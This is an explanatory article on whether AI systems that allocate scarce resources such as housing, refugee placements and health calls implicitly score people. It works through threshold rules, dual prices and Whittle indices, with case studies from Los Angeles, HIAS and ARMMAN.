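# Detecting implicit scoring of people in AI systems that allocate resources

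## How AI systems allocate resources, and what counts as a score

Public agencies and hospitals regularly have to allocate scarce resources. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) gives permanent housing, donor kidneys and ventilators as examples, and the same problem arises in transport and home care. An *allocation optimizer* is a system that decides who gets a scarce resource by maximizing an objective under constraints. It takes in information about people, a measure of what counts as a good result and a limit on the resources available. It outputs an allocation in which, for example, one person gets a flat, another gets help with the rent and a third gets neither.

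That description contains no score, but it may seem that a system must rate two applicants somehow to pick one over the other. This matters legally where governments ban "social scoring", however the law defines it. Whether an allocation optimizer rates people depends on which of several meanings of "rating" is used.

Los Angeles County is a useful first example because agencies there have long used a scoring system for homeless people, and researchers have built an optimizer to compare with it. Vox (2024) reported at least 75,000 homeless people in the county and about 17,000 waiting for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with continuing help from a case manager. About four more places were needed for every one available.

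### Scoring people and serving them in order

In the older design, staff or software calculate a number for each person, and people receive help in order of those numbers. The best-known American example is a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions released it in 2013, soon after the federal housing department began to require local agencies to assess homeless people in a standard way. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022) reports that agencies in at least 39 states had adopted it by 2015. The VI-SPDAT is not AI, and a clerk can add up the score by hand. A machine-learning model that produces a risk score for each applicant has the same design but uses a more complicated calculation.

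OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2015), the form for single adults, usually takes less than seven minutes and asks mostly yes-or-no questions. A person aged 60 or over gets one point. Housing history can add up to two points, risks four, daily functioning four and health six, for a maximum of 17. The points are coarse, since four contacts with emergency rooms, ambulances, crisis lines, police or jails in six months earn the same single point as forty. A total of 0 to 3 leads to no housing intervention, 4 to 7 to an assessment for rapid re-housing (a short-term rent subsidy), and 8 or more to an assessment for permanent supportive housing.

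Los Angeles turned these bands into a queue. People who scored from 8 to 17 were ranked by score for supportive housing, and human matchers then paired them with units (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, 2025). Factors other than rank also affected placement. Some buildings took only veterans over 55 (Los Angeles Times, 2023), and case managers could press for a client whose score seemed too low. CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), the final report of a three-year research project on the Los Angeles questionnaires, reports that 14% of the people who entered supportive housing during one study period had no VI-SPDAT score. So even when everyone agrees that a score exists, that doesn't establish how much it decided. OrgCode has always maintained that the tool was meant to assist decisions and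 that communities were wrong to let it determine them.

People who answered the questions did not necessarily learn their score. The Greater Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System (2018) instructed surveyors not to volunteer the score or explain the scoring, because "we do not want people being referred to as numbers". Surveyors could share the general housing recommendation. A respondent who did not know to ask would have left with a *concealed score*, a score that nobody discloses to the person scored.

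OrgCode announced in December 2020 that communities should phase out the VI-SPDAT. The CESTTRR team then tested how well the tool detected what it was meant to detect, which the team and its community partners defined as the risk of events such as jail, hospitalization, psychiatric holds or death. It did not do much better than a random guess. Black and Latino clients also tended to score lower than White clients even when they were more likely to come to harm. The score bands did not match the supply of housing either. More than 60% of respondents scored high enough for supportive housing, while 8% received it within a year and 12% within two.

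Los Angeles moved away from the tool in stages. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) still required adults to have a score of 8 or a referral from a case conference, but then prioritised them by time spent homeless or enrolled in a programme. The threshold still applied two years later, when a councilmember complained in a motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2025) that flats often stood empty while people who could move in at once scored too low to be matched. By April 2026 the county was training staff on a 19-question replacement, according to a notice for Los Angeles County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026). The old tool has lasted longer elsewhere. KFF Health News cited an estimate that two-thirds of US homeless agencies were still using it after the findings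 of racial bias.

The replacement is also a score, though researchers built it on better evidence. It ranks people by how likely they are to come to harm, which doesn't determine who should get which kind of help. Someone at high risk may do well with a short-term subsidy, while someone at lower risk may need supportive housing. The CESTTRR team therefore warned that a risk score "is not the same thing as a resource allocation rule", and then tried out an allocation rule.

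### Computing the allocation directly

In the newer design, the software allocates resources without first ranking people. The *objective* is the quantity the software maximizes, such as the number of people who stay housed. A *constraint* is a condition that any acceptable allocation must meet, such as a limit on the number of flats or a requirement that racial groups receive them at equal rates. A *policy* is a rule that turns the information on file about a person into a decision.

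Tang and colleagues designed such a policy for Los Angeles. They began with records of people's answers to the VI-SPDAT, the help they received and what happened to them afterwards. From these they estimated how likely a person with given characteristics is to stay out of homelessness with supportive housing, with a short-term subsidy and with services but no housing. They then calculated a shadow price for each scarce option, which reflects what others lose when one person uses a unit of it. The policy subtracts the shadow price from the estimated outcome and puts the person in the queue for the option with the highest result. Each queue assigns places in order of arrival.

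Tang and colleagues estimate that this policy would have raised the rate of exit from homelessness by 5.16%, or about 500 more people a year. The estimate comes from past records, not a trial, so it holds only if those records capture whatever led staff to house some people and not others. In an earlier proof of concept for the CESTTRR report, the researchers added fairness constraints. One version required that minority groups receive housing at least as often as White people, and another required that they do at least as well afterwards. Neither requirement lowered the share of good outcomes by more than 0.01 percentage points.

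A person's VI-SPDAT total depends only on their answers, while their assignment in the optimizer also depends on the stock of housing. If the county built many more supportive units and the researchers reran the calculation, the price of a unit would fall and some people would move to a different queue, even though their answers had not changed.

The Los Angeles optimizer still produces numbers about individuals that could count as scores. It produces no single ranking, but before each decision it estimates that person's outcome under every option, and an agency could easily keep those estimates on file. The CESTTRR team pointed out that a spreadsheet could do the arithmetic and that, with simple enough models, so could pen and paper. The system remains a proposal. Johnston and colleagues presented it to 13 Los Angeles policymakers, who welcomed the idea of an AI matching tool that works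 alongside human staff but did not agree on its design.

Other optimizers leave less to inspect. A solver, a program that searches for the best allocation, can compare whole allocations by their totals and output a list of names. A *neural network* can take in applicants' files and output names in one pass. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good. The intermediate values that the layers compute for a particular input are the network's *activations*. Engineers can train such a network by *reinforcement learning*, in which it makes choices, receives a numerical reward for the results and becomes more likely to make the choices that led to higher rewards. Nobody has to specify a score for each applicant at any stage, and the activations are unlabelled.

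### The explicit score and three kinds of valuation

People may mean different things by a "hidden score", and an invented example helps to separate these meanings. Suppose a city has two vacant flats and three applicants. It wants as many of the applicants as possible to be housed two years from now, and it has an estimate of each person's chances.

| Applicant | Chance of being housed with a flat | Chance without one |
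|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 60% |
| Ben | 70% | 20% |
| Carla | 50% | 10% |

An *explicit score* is a number, rank or label for a person that the system is designed to compute and store. To establish that one exists, an investigator needs the form, the code or the database, which someone must first obtain if the score is concealed. The news organization The Markup obtained the Los Angeles scoring data through public records requests, as the Los Angeles Times reported. If the city files questionnaire totals for all three applicants but gives the flats to whoever applied first, the totals are explicit scores. But the city is not maximizing anything, so there is no objective that implies a value for each person.

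Now suppose that the city replaces the questionnaire with a solver. For each possible pair of recipients, the solver adds up all three people's chances of being housed. If Ben and Carla get the flats, the expected number of people housed is 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.8. For Ana and Ben it is 1.7, and for Ana and Carla 1.6. The solver therefore prints "Ben, Carla". It never calculates a figure for Ben alone, but anyone with the table can work out that a flat raises his chance by 50 percentage points, Carla's by 40 and Ana's by 30. Ana comes last although her prospects are the best of the three, because she gains least from a flat. These gains are an *implied valuation*, a per-person value that follows mathematically from the objective and the constraints, whether or not anything computes it. An investigator who has the objective and constraints that the system really uses, and the estimates that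 go into them, can derive these values on paper without watching the system run.

The next kind, a *behavioural valuation*, can be found only by watching the system run. It is a value for each person that an observer fits to the system's choices and that reproduces those choices. It can be missing even where the objective implies a value for everyone. Suppose the city replaces the solver with a neural network trained on the same objective, and the training goes badly. With one flat to give and two applicants at a time, the network picks Ben over Carla, Carla over Ana, and Ana over Ben. No set of numbers can reproduce all three choices, so there is no behavioural valuation, even though the objective still implies the same order as before. To find a behavioural valuation, the observer needs a record of decisions that includes the people who lost out as well as those who won, and has to check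 the fitted numbers against decisions that weren't used to fit them.

Scores can predict all of a system's choices without revealing how it made them. Suppose a better-trained network always favours Ben over Carla and either of them over Ana. An observer who assigns Ben 3, Carla 2 and Ana 1 will predict every decision. The same numbers would predict the decisions of a clerk who looks up the winner of each pair on a printed card, even though the card lists no value for any individual. The network might similarly have memorized the winner of each pair.

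A *represented valuation* is a per-person value that a network encodes in its internal activity and uses in its decisions. Researchers need access to the network itself to establish that one exists. They first train a *probe*, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from the activations, to check whether the suspected value is there. Because activations can carry information that doesn't affect the output, they then need a *causal intervention*, in which they raise the value for Ana inside the network without changing her file and see whether she now gets the flat. The value they find may also differ from the one the objective implies. For example, a network trained to keep people housed could rank applicants by how often they had called an ambulance.

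## Valuations implied by optimizing under scarcity

The implied valuation of Ana, Ben and Carla was easy to find because the city's objective was a sum with one term for each applicant and each applicant would use exactly one flat. Many real allocation problems have that form or come close to it. For these, a short derivation shows what the objective determines about each person and what the budget adds. But fairly small departures from that form can leave people without stable individual values.

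### The threshold rule

Let bᵢ be the benefit person i would get from a flat, in whatever units the objective counts. Let xᵢ be 1 if the person gets a flat and 0 otherwise. With k flats, the problem is to

maximize Σ bᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ k.

The limit makes each decision depend on all the others. The standard way around this is to replace the limit with a charge of λ for every flat handed out. The symbol λ stands for a number that is zero or more, called the *multiplier*. Adding the charge to the objective gives

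Σ bᵢxᵢ + λ(k − Σ xᵢ) = Σ (bᵢ − λ)xᵢ + λk.

Each person has a separate term on the right-hand side, and λk is a constant. To maximize the expression, it is enough to consider the applicants one at a time and serve applicant i if bᵢ exceeds λ. If bᵢ equals λ, either decision will do.

If this rule allocates exactly k flats at some λ, its allocation also solves the original problem. For any allocation within the limit, the charge term cannot be negative, so the expression is at least as large as the total benefit. The rule's allocation maximizes the expression, and its charge term is zero, so the maximum equals its total benefit. Therefore, no allocation within the limit has a higher total benefit.

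Suppose there are two flats and five applicants, with benefits of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2.

| Applicant | Benefit | Benefit minus λ, if λ = 6 | Benefit minus λ, if λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| E | 2 | −4 | −5 |

A and B get the flats, for a total of 16, and any λ from 6 to 7 supports that result. The lower end is the shadow price as usually defined, because a third flat would go to C and add 6. The upper end is the amount the total would fall with one flat fewer, because B would lose a flat worth 7. The values bᵢ − λ are therefore not unique, and B may be anywhere from exactly on the threshold to 1 above it. The order of the applicants and the differences between their values are the same at every λ.

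As in the Los Angeles optimizer, the shadow price of a flat falls as more flats become available. With three flats, it is between 4 and 6, and C gets one. With six, it is zero, and everyone who would benefit gets a flat.

A third candidate for "the value of a person" is the amount by which the best total would fall if that person left the pool. Without A the total drops from 16 to 13, and without B it drops to 15. Without C, D or E it stays at 16, so all three have a value of zero on this measure, even though the objective distinguishes between them. An investigator who reports an implied valuation should therefore state whether it is the benefit, the benefit minus the price, or the loss to the total. When a system acts on the same people repeatedly, the corresponding quantity is the Whittle index, which is the subsidy for leaving a person alone that would make a planner indifferent between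 acting and not acting on that person.

Each added constraint has its own multiplier. Suppose that at least one of the two flats must go to a local applicant, and only D and E are local. The best allocation is now A and D, with a total of 13. One set of multipliers that supports it is a price of 8 per flat and a credit of 5 for each local applicant. D then scores 4 + 5 − 8 = 1 and B scores 7 − 8 = −1, so D passes the threshold and B doesn't. Tang and colleagues' Los Angeles housing optimizer handles racial fairness this way, using the multipliers on the fairness constraints to adjust the price of each kind of housing for each group. Two people with identical estimated outcomes can then have different implied values because they belong to different groups.

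Tang and colleagues took the subtraction from bid-price controls, an old commercial technique that airlines and hotels use to accept a booking only if its revenue exceeds the combined prices of the capacity it would take up. They also describe a 2013 scheme by Bertsimas and others for allocating donor kidneys. It turns the valuation implied by an optimization problem into an explicit score by approximating estimated outcomes minus multipliers with a simple linear formula.

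### Prices for places and values for people

When each person can go to one of several different places, such as flats, towns or hospital beds, the benefit depends on who goes where. Finding the best set of pairings is called the *assignment problem*. Solymosi (2023), in *Sensitivity of fair prices in assignment market*, traces it to Koopmans and Beckmann, who formulated it in 1957 and proved that there are prices that lead self-interested traders to the best overall result.

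Shapley and Shubik's *The Assignment Game I* analyzes prices in a market of homeowners and buyers. Each possible sale has a gain, the amount by which the buyer values the house more than the owner does. The assignment problem has a companion problem, its *dual*, which attaches a number to every house and every buyer. The numbers must have the smallest possible total, with none negative and the two numbers in every possible pairing adding up to at least the gain from that pairing. That total always equals the largest gain the market can produce, so the numbers divide the gain among the participants.

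These *dual variables* are seldom unique. In one example with three houses and three buyers, the best sales produce a gain of $16,000, and the second buyer's share can be anything from $3,000 to $5,000. In another, eight people each have a horse to sell and ten want to buy one. Any price from $21 to $21.50 leads to the same five sales, much as any λ from 6 to 7 gives housing to A and B. The sixth buyer's offer of $21 sets the lower end of the range, even though that buyer gets no horse and has a dual value of zero. *Equitable Core Imputations via a New Adaptation of The Primal-Dual Framework* (Vazirani, 2024) points out that an arbitrary solution of this kind guarantees nothing about fairness to an individual, and sets out criteria for choosing a better one. So even someone with the full mathematical problem needs a further rule to get one number per person from the dual.

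A high dual value also does not mean that a person has priority. Suppose an agency has one place left in town X and plenty in town Y. Nadia has an 80% chance of finding work in X and 70% in Y, while Omar has 60% in X and 20% in Y. The best plan sends Omar to X and Nadia to Y, for 1.3 expected jobs instead of 1.0. Places in Y have a shadow price of zero because there are spare ones, and any shadow price from 0.1 to 0.4 for the place in X is consistent with the plan. At 0.25, Nadia's dual value is 0.70 and Omar's is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. Her dual value is twice his, but he gets the place in X, where both would be more likely to find work, because going there instead of Y raises his chance by 40 percentage points and would raise hers by only 10.

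### Refugee placement

HIAS, an American refugee resettlement agency, has used prices of this kind. The US government assigned it a batch of refugees each week, and from 2017 a program called Annie Moore suggested which local partner organization should receive each family. The goal was to maximize the expected number of refugees who would find work soon after arrival, within each partner's yearly limit on how many people it could take. The program originally optimized each week's batch separately, so it filled the most promising towns early in the year, partly with families who would have done almost as well elsewhere.

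Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*, added a charge for using up a place. Their method simulates the rest of the year by drawing families at random from those who arrived in the previous six months. It solves the assignment problem for the simulated families and takes the shadow price of a place with each partner. After averaging the prices over several simulations, it sends each real family to the partner where the following is highest:

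expected number of family members in work − family size × price of a place.

On HIAS records from 2014 to 2019, the new method reached over 98% of the employment that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with roughly 90% for the week-by-week method in most years. For both figures, Ahani and colleagues treat the program's own employment predictions as the truth, so the comparison shows that the new method makes better use of the places if those predictions are right.

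A family's result after subtracting the price depends partly on a forecast of how many other people will arrive, as the exceptional years show. In 2018, arrivals filled only 48% of the final capacity, and the week-by-week method did about as well as the new method from Ahani and colleagues because there was little scarcity. In 2017, the Trump administration sharply cut refugee admissions. When Ahani and colleagues ran their method with the capacities announced at the start of that year, it held back places for people who never came and reached 95% of the optimum.

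The updated program shows staff this result, the *adjusted employment score*, as a colour. A family's tile is green with a given partner if the score is positive, and red if the placement would reduce future employment by more than the family itself is expected to gain. Staff can drag the tile to another partner, see how the score changes and override the suggestion. The score is explicit, but it rates a placement rather than a family, so the same family can be green in one town and red in another.

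There may also be no price that produces the best allocation, because families differ in size and are kept together. Suppose a hostel has four beds, a family of three would gain 9 in total, and two couples would gain 5 each. The best choice is the two couples, for a total of 10. The price of a bed must be at least 3 to keep the family out but at most 2.5 to let the couples in, so no price works. With three beds, the best choice would be the family. Each household has a definite benefit, but the order of priority depends on how many beds there are. Ahani and colleagues acknowledge that their prices are only approximate for this reason. The approximation made almost no difference in their tests, because most partners could take far more people than a typical family contains.

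### When one person's benefit depends on another's

In a variation on the example with five applicants, C cares for D. Housing only one of them brings the same benefit as before, 6 for C or 4 for D, but housing both brings 17 instead of 10. With one flat, the optimizer ranks the applicants A, B, C, D, E, meaning that A gets the flat, B gets it if A withdraws, and so on. With two flats, it picks C and D because housing them brings a total benefit of 17, compared with 16 for A and B.

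Adding up fixed scores for the people housed cannot reproduce both decisions. With one flat, A must score higher than D. With two flats, C and D together must score higher than A and C, so D must score higher than A.

Oddly, A gets a flat when there is one or when there are three, but not when there are two. With three flats, the best total is 26, which comes from giving them to A, C and D. The first flat adds 9 to the best total, the second adds 8 and the third adds 9. No single price per flat would therefore lead to exactly two being handed out, because it would have to be at most 8 for the second flat to be worth handing out and at least 9 for the third not to be.

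The optimizer's choice between B and C can change even when the number of flats stays at two. It chooses C over B when D is in the pool, but if D withdraws, it houses A and B. C's contribution is 13 if D has the other flat and 6 if A has it. Both figures follow from the objective, and there is no reason to prefer one over the other as C's value.

The city could treat C and D as one household with a benefit of 17 and a need for two flats. This is sensible when the city knows who depends on whom, but the value then belongs to the household, and the bed-counting problem from the hostel applies again.

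*Team Performance with Test Scores* (Kleinberg and Raghu, 2015) studies whether a score can still give nearly the best result when choosing a team of k people from a pool of candidates. The score can be any function of the individual, but it can't depend on who else is in the pool. If the team's output is the sum of its members' outputs, picking the k people with the highest individual outputs is optimal. If the team's output is the best single result that any member achieves, no such score is guaranteed to find the best team, but scoring candidates by their best result over k attempts always selects a team whose output is within a constant factor of the best possible.

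For other objectives, every score can fail badly. Suppose each candidate brings a set of ideas and the team's value is the number of different ideas it has. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that, for any score, there is a pool in which the k top scorers have only k + 1 ideas between them while another team of k has k². For a team of ten, that is 11 ideas against 100. The same failure occurs when value comes from pairs of people who work well together, as with C and D but on a larger scale. Their theorems concern the worst possible pool, so a score might do well enough on a city's actual applicants, but only a test on those applicants could show whether it does.

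Proving that applicants affect one another is not enough to rule out a valuation, because one can exist despite some interactions. If housing C and D together brought a bonus of 1 instead of 7, the order A, B, C, D, E would still predict every choice, from any subset of the five and with any number of flats. The bonus has to exceed 3 before D can displace B. A similar issue arose in economics, where Koopmans and Beckmann had indicated that no set of site rents could sustain the best placement of factories that ship goods to one another at a cost. Hartwick (1973), in *Price Sustainabilty of Location Assignments*, found a counterexample and concluded that the pattern of the interactions is crucial.

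### Lotteries and the whole distribution

So far each applicant has either received a flat or not, but an optimizer can also assign probabilities. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) studies policies that give each person a probability of receiving one of k units, with the probabilities adding up to k. The paper multiplies each person's benefit by that person's probability, then combines the results with a *social welfare function*, a formula that turns everyone's benefits into one figure for the group. One such formula is the plain sum, and others favour the worse off to varying degrees.

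The choice of formula can change the allocation completely. The table covers the original five applicants, without the bonus for C and D, when two flats are available. Its columns give the probabilities that maximize the sum of expected benefits, their geometric mean and the smallest of them, respectively.

| Applicant | Benefit | Sum | Geometric mean | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 100% | 40% | 19% |
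| B | 7 | 100% | 40% | 24% |
| C | 6 | 0% | 40% | 28% |
| D | 4 | 0% | 40% | 43% |
| E | 2 | 0% | 40% | 85% |

If the optimizer maximizes the sum of expected benefits, the threshold rule returns and chance plays no part. If it maximizes the smallest expected benefit, it equalizes everyone at about 1.7, so E, who gains least from a flat, gets the highest probability. Maximizing the geometric mean produces an equal lottery whatever the benefits are, because multiplying one person's benefit by a constant multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. The benefits therefore can't be inferred from the allocation, even though they are in the objective. A multiplier still exists, but at the best policy every applicant's marginal value equals it, so no applicant ranks above another. A city might also choose a lottery without maximizing anything, in which case there is no objective from which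 to derive a value.

The priorities a formula implies depend on whether it is applied to people's chances or to final results. Pardeshi and colleagues assume that a person without a unit gets zero benefit, and they note that several welfare functions become useless if applied after the draw. With two flats and five applicants, the smallest final benefit is zero whoever wins, and so is the geometric mean. Every allocation ties under either measure, so neither implies an order of priority. Any order the system shows must then come from how its software breaks ties.

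If people without a flat instead have some positive level of wellbeing, maximizing the geometric mean of everyone's final wellbeing does imply a value for each person. It is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the logarithms of everyone's wellbeing, so each person's value is the amount a flat would raise the logarithm of their wellbeing. A welfare function can therefore penalize inequality and still lead to the threshold rule.

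By contrast, when a formula depends on rank, the choice between two people can depend on a third person's wellbeing. The Gini family, one of the three that Pardeshi and colleagues use, ranks people from worst off to best off and gives more weight to the lower positions. In an example with three people, F, G and H, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. A flat would raise F's wellbeing from 20 to 27 or G's from 10 to 14, and H is not eligible for it. If H's wellbeing is 5, housing G gives a weighted total of 63 and housing F gives 62. If H's wellbeing is 40, housing F gives 124 and housing G gives 122. The change in H's wellbeing reverses the choice between F and G, so a value for F worked out from F's file alone cannot account for it.

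### What guarantees a single ranking

Scoring each person served 1 and everyone else 0 reproduces any single decision. A valuation is meaningful only if the same scores also reproduce the system's decisions when the applicants or the number of units change.

In economic research on school admissions, *Choice and Market Design* (2021) proves that, for a fixed number of places q, choices amount to taking the top q people from one list exactly when two conditions hold. The chooser must fill every place while candidates remain, and must never reject someone in favour of a person lower on the list. The list for ten places may still differ from the list for eleven.

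Doğan, Doğan and Yıldız (2019), in *Lexicographic Choice Under Variable Capacity Constraints*, give the conditions under which a single list can account for the choices made at every capacity. Places must again never go unfilled while candidates remain. Also, if person *a* is ever chosen over person *b*, then *b* must never be chosen over *a*, from any pool and with any number of places. C and D break this rule, as do the quota for local applicants and the rank-based welfare function. Boston's school district wanted neighbourhood children to have priority for half of each school's seats. Doğan and colleagues observe that no single list of pupils can achieve this, though no child's benefit depends on another's.

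An optimizer always satisfies the condition if supply is the only constraint, everyone served uses the same amount of one resource, and the objective is a sum of positive benefits that each depend only on what one person receives. It then serves the people with the largest benefits in any pool, breaking ties in a fixed order. With several kinds of resource, the objective assigns a benefit to each pairing of a person with a resource, and these benefits may not reduce to one number per person. Outside these conditions a single ranking may still exist, as it did when the bonus for C and D was small, but showing this requires the actual numbers as well as the form of the problem.

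## Valuations in systems that allocate repeatedly and learn

The optimizers described so far allocate each flat once and count the result. Health workers who phone patients every week face a harder problem, because a call today also affects who will need one next month. The standard tool for such problems is a *value function*, which gives the total future reward a planner can expect from each situation, or *state*. The reward is whatever the objective counts, such as one point for each patient who follows the programme that week. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.8, a point next week is worth 0.8 of a point now, and a point the week after is worth 0.64.

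If V(s) stands for the value of state s under the best decisions, then V(s) is the largest *action value* Q(s, a) among the available actions a, where

Q(s, a) = reward now + γ × expected value of the next state.

If the state describes everyone in the programme at once, the value function V(s) gives one number for the whole programme rather than one for each person. This function is impractical to compute, since even thirty people who can each be in one of two states have over a billion combined states. The usual workaround is to give each person a separate value function, which introduces a ranking of people.

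### The restless bandit and the Whittle index

In a *restless bandit*, each person is modeled as a small random process that changes state from one round to the next whether or not anyone helps, and the planner can help only k people per round. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that keep changing even when nobody plays them. No efficient method is known for finding the best plan. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed an approximation in which the planner helps the k people with the highest *Whittle indices* each round. To define a person's index, suppose the planner collects a subsidy, written m below, in every round it leaves that person alone. The index is the value of m at which helping the person now and leaving them alone are equally good for the planner.

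Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, define the index of a person in state u as

W(u) = the smallest m for which Qᵐ(u, 0) = Qᵐ(u, 1),

where 1 means helping and 0 means not helping. The action values now include the subsidy:

Qᵐ(s, 0) = m + R(s) + γ Σ P(s, 0, s′) Vᵐ(s′)

Qᵐ(s, 1) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, 1, s′) Vᵐ(s′)

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and Vᵐ(s) is the larger of the two action values. The definition makes sense only if the person is *indexable*, meaning that raising the subsidy never makes helping worthwhile in a state where it wasn't already.

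Suppose a programme sends recorded health messages every week and earns one point for each mother who listens. Staff can phone a few mothers to encourage them to listen. The invented figures below are for two mothers, Meena and Rupa, with γ = 0.8.

| | Chance of listening next week without a call | With a call |
|---|---|---|
| Meena, if listening now | 70% | 75% |
| Meena, if not listening now | 20% | 50% |
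| Rupa, in either state | 20% | 60% |

Let D be the difference in value between Meena listening and not listening. If she is not listening, a call raises her chance of listening next week by 30 percentage points, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.3 × D = 0.24D. If she is listening, a call is worth only 0.8 × 0.05 × D = 0.04D. At the subsidy that makes calling and not calling equally good when she isn't listening, the planner therefore doesn't call her when she is, and D can be calculated from her chances without a call. Listening now brings one point and raises her chance of listening next week from 20% to 70%, so D = 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × D, which gives D = 5/3. Her index when not listening is 0.24 × 5/3 = 0.40. The same method gives 0.05 when she is listening.

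For Rupa, whether she listens this week makes no difference to next week, so D = 1 and her index is always 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If neither is listening and there is one call to make, Meena has the higher index because the effect of a call on her lasts. A planner who looked only one week ahead would call Rupa, because a call raises her chance of listening by 40 percentage points and Meena's by 30. Once Meena starts listening, her index falls to 0.05, below Rupa's.

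The stated objective is only the total amount of listening, with no term for how much either mother matters. The ranking comes from splitting the total into one problem per person and applying a penalty for each call, as with the multiplier λ in the one-off case.

With repeated allocation, however, the index order may be far from the best one. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (Ghosh, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme in which half the patients are "greedy" and half "reliable". A greedy patient who gets a call takes part for one week, worth one point, and then leaves for good. A reliable patient takes part as long as the calls continue, and each week is worth slightly less than a point. Anyone who does not get a call in a given week drops out permanently, and there are enough calls for half the patients.

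The greedy patients have the higher index, so they get all the calls in the first week. By the following week they have left, and so have the reliable patients whom nobody called. If a reliable patient is worth 0.9 points a week and γ is 0.9, the best policy scores at least nine times as many points as the index policy, and the ratio grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The index goes wrong because it values every unused call at the subsidy, but calls in this programme are worthless once everyone has left. If new greedy patients enrolled every week, putting them first would be right. An investigator who finds a Whittle index in a system's code has found an explicit score, but still has to check whether ranking people by it serves the system's objective.

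### Maternal health calls in India

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, has put such an index into practice. Its mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers 141 free recorded health messages over 21 months. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 40% of the women enrolled listened for no more than 30 seconds in half of the calls they answered. ARMMAN's staff can phone women to encourage them, but there are too few staff to phone everyone.

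Nishtala and colleagues first built a model that predicts which women will stop listening. In a pilot with women the model had flagged, 37.6% of those assigned to receive a phone call went on to listen regularly, compared with 23.3% of those who got no extra contact. But the model could not identify who would benefit most from a call, so the team turned to a restless bandit. The CESTTRR team found the same gap between a risk score and a rule for allocating housing.

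*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 23,003 women, randomly divided into three groups, for seven weeks. A woman counted as engaged in a week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Each week the researchers compared the number of engaged women with the number at the start, and added up the shortfalls, which they call engagement drops. The staff who made the calls did not know which group a woman was in.

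| Group | Women | Calls from ARMMAN staff | Engagement drops prevented, compared with standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | 7,668 | About 225 a week, highest index first | 622 (32.0%), p = 0.044 |
| Round robin | 7,668 | The same number, in order of enrolment | 101 (5.2%), p = 0.740 |
| Standard care | 7,667 | None, unless the woman asked for one | (1,944 drops in total) |

Comparing the index group with the round-robin group tests whether it matters who gets the calls, since both groups received the same number. The index group had 28.3% fewer drops, with a p-value of 0.098, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of whom to call had made no difference. Mate and colleagues count this as significant, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence for the ranking itself is weaker than the evidence for the ranking and calls combined.

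In the first week, the index sent every call to women who were not engaged, compared with 64% of calls under round robin. By week seven, 31.2% of those women in the index group were engaged, compared with 13.7% in the round-robin group.

Mate and colleagues calculated the index by cluster rather than for each woman separately. Few women had received enough calls for anyone to estimate how a particular woman responds, so they sorted 4,238 women from an earlier intake into 40 clusters by how their listening changed from week to week without calls. They then trained a model to assign new women to clusters from their registration details, including age, education, income and who in the family owned the phone. Everyone in a cluster had the same transition probabilities, so with 40 clusters and two states there were only 80 possible index values for 7,668 women, or about 96 women per value on average.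 In the first week, all the calls went to members of four clusters.

A woman's place in the order therefore depended on how a group of similar women had behaved the year before and on whether she had listened in the past week. The index is an explicit score for her, because the system looks it up under her name and acts on it, but most of the information in it is about other people. It also measures how much a call would add, so it is low both for a woman who will keep listening anyway and for one whom a call is unlikely to influence.

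An index can also lead to better choices even when the estimates behind it are less accurate. Wang and colleagues trained a model on ARMMAN's records to produce the best allocation instead of the most accurate predictions. In tests on groups of 639 women with 18 calls a week, they estimated that conventional training did no better than choosing women at random, leading to about 15 more messages heard over seven weeks than making no calls. Their method led to about 50 more than making no calls, although its predictions were slightly less accurate. An index from such a model may be a good guide to whom to call even if it doesn't accurately describe how any of the women will behave.

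ARMMAN adopted this kind of model, which had served 350,000 mothers by 2024. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the calls changed what mothers did. The researchers randomly divided 34,453 women, enrolled in three monthly cohorts, between a group eligible for calls and a control group. They ran the algorithm on both groups but phoned only women in the first, so they could compare women who got a call with women who would have got one. The index, they write, "signifies the algorithm's preference for intervening on a particular beneficiary". They paired women whose indices differed by less than 0.01. Interviewers surveyed 701 women who had answered a call and 850 controls, without knowing which group each woman was in.

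In the first two cohorts, 30.6% of the women who had answered a call were taking calcium after giving birth, compared with 24.4% of controls (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). The strongest result was on the baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). This question seems to have measured how heavy the babies were, because 99% of both groups said they knew the weight and answers of 2.5 or more were scored as correct. Dasgupta and colleagues instead interpret the result as better knowledge. The third cohort showed no significant difference, perhaps because its members already listened more.

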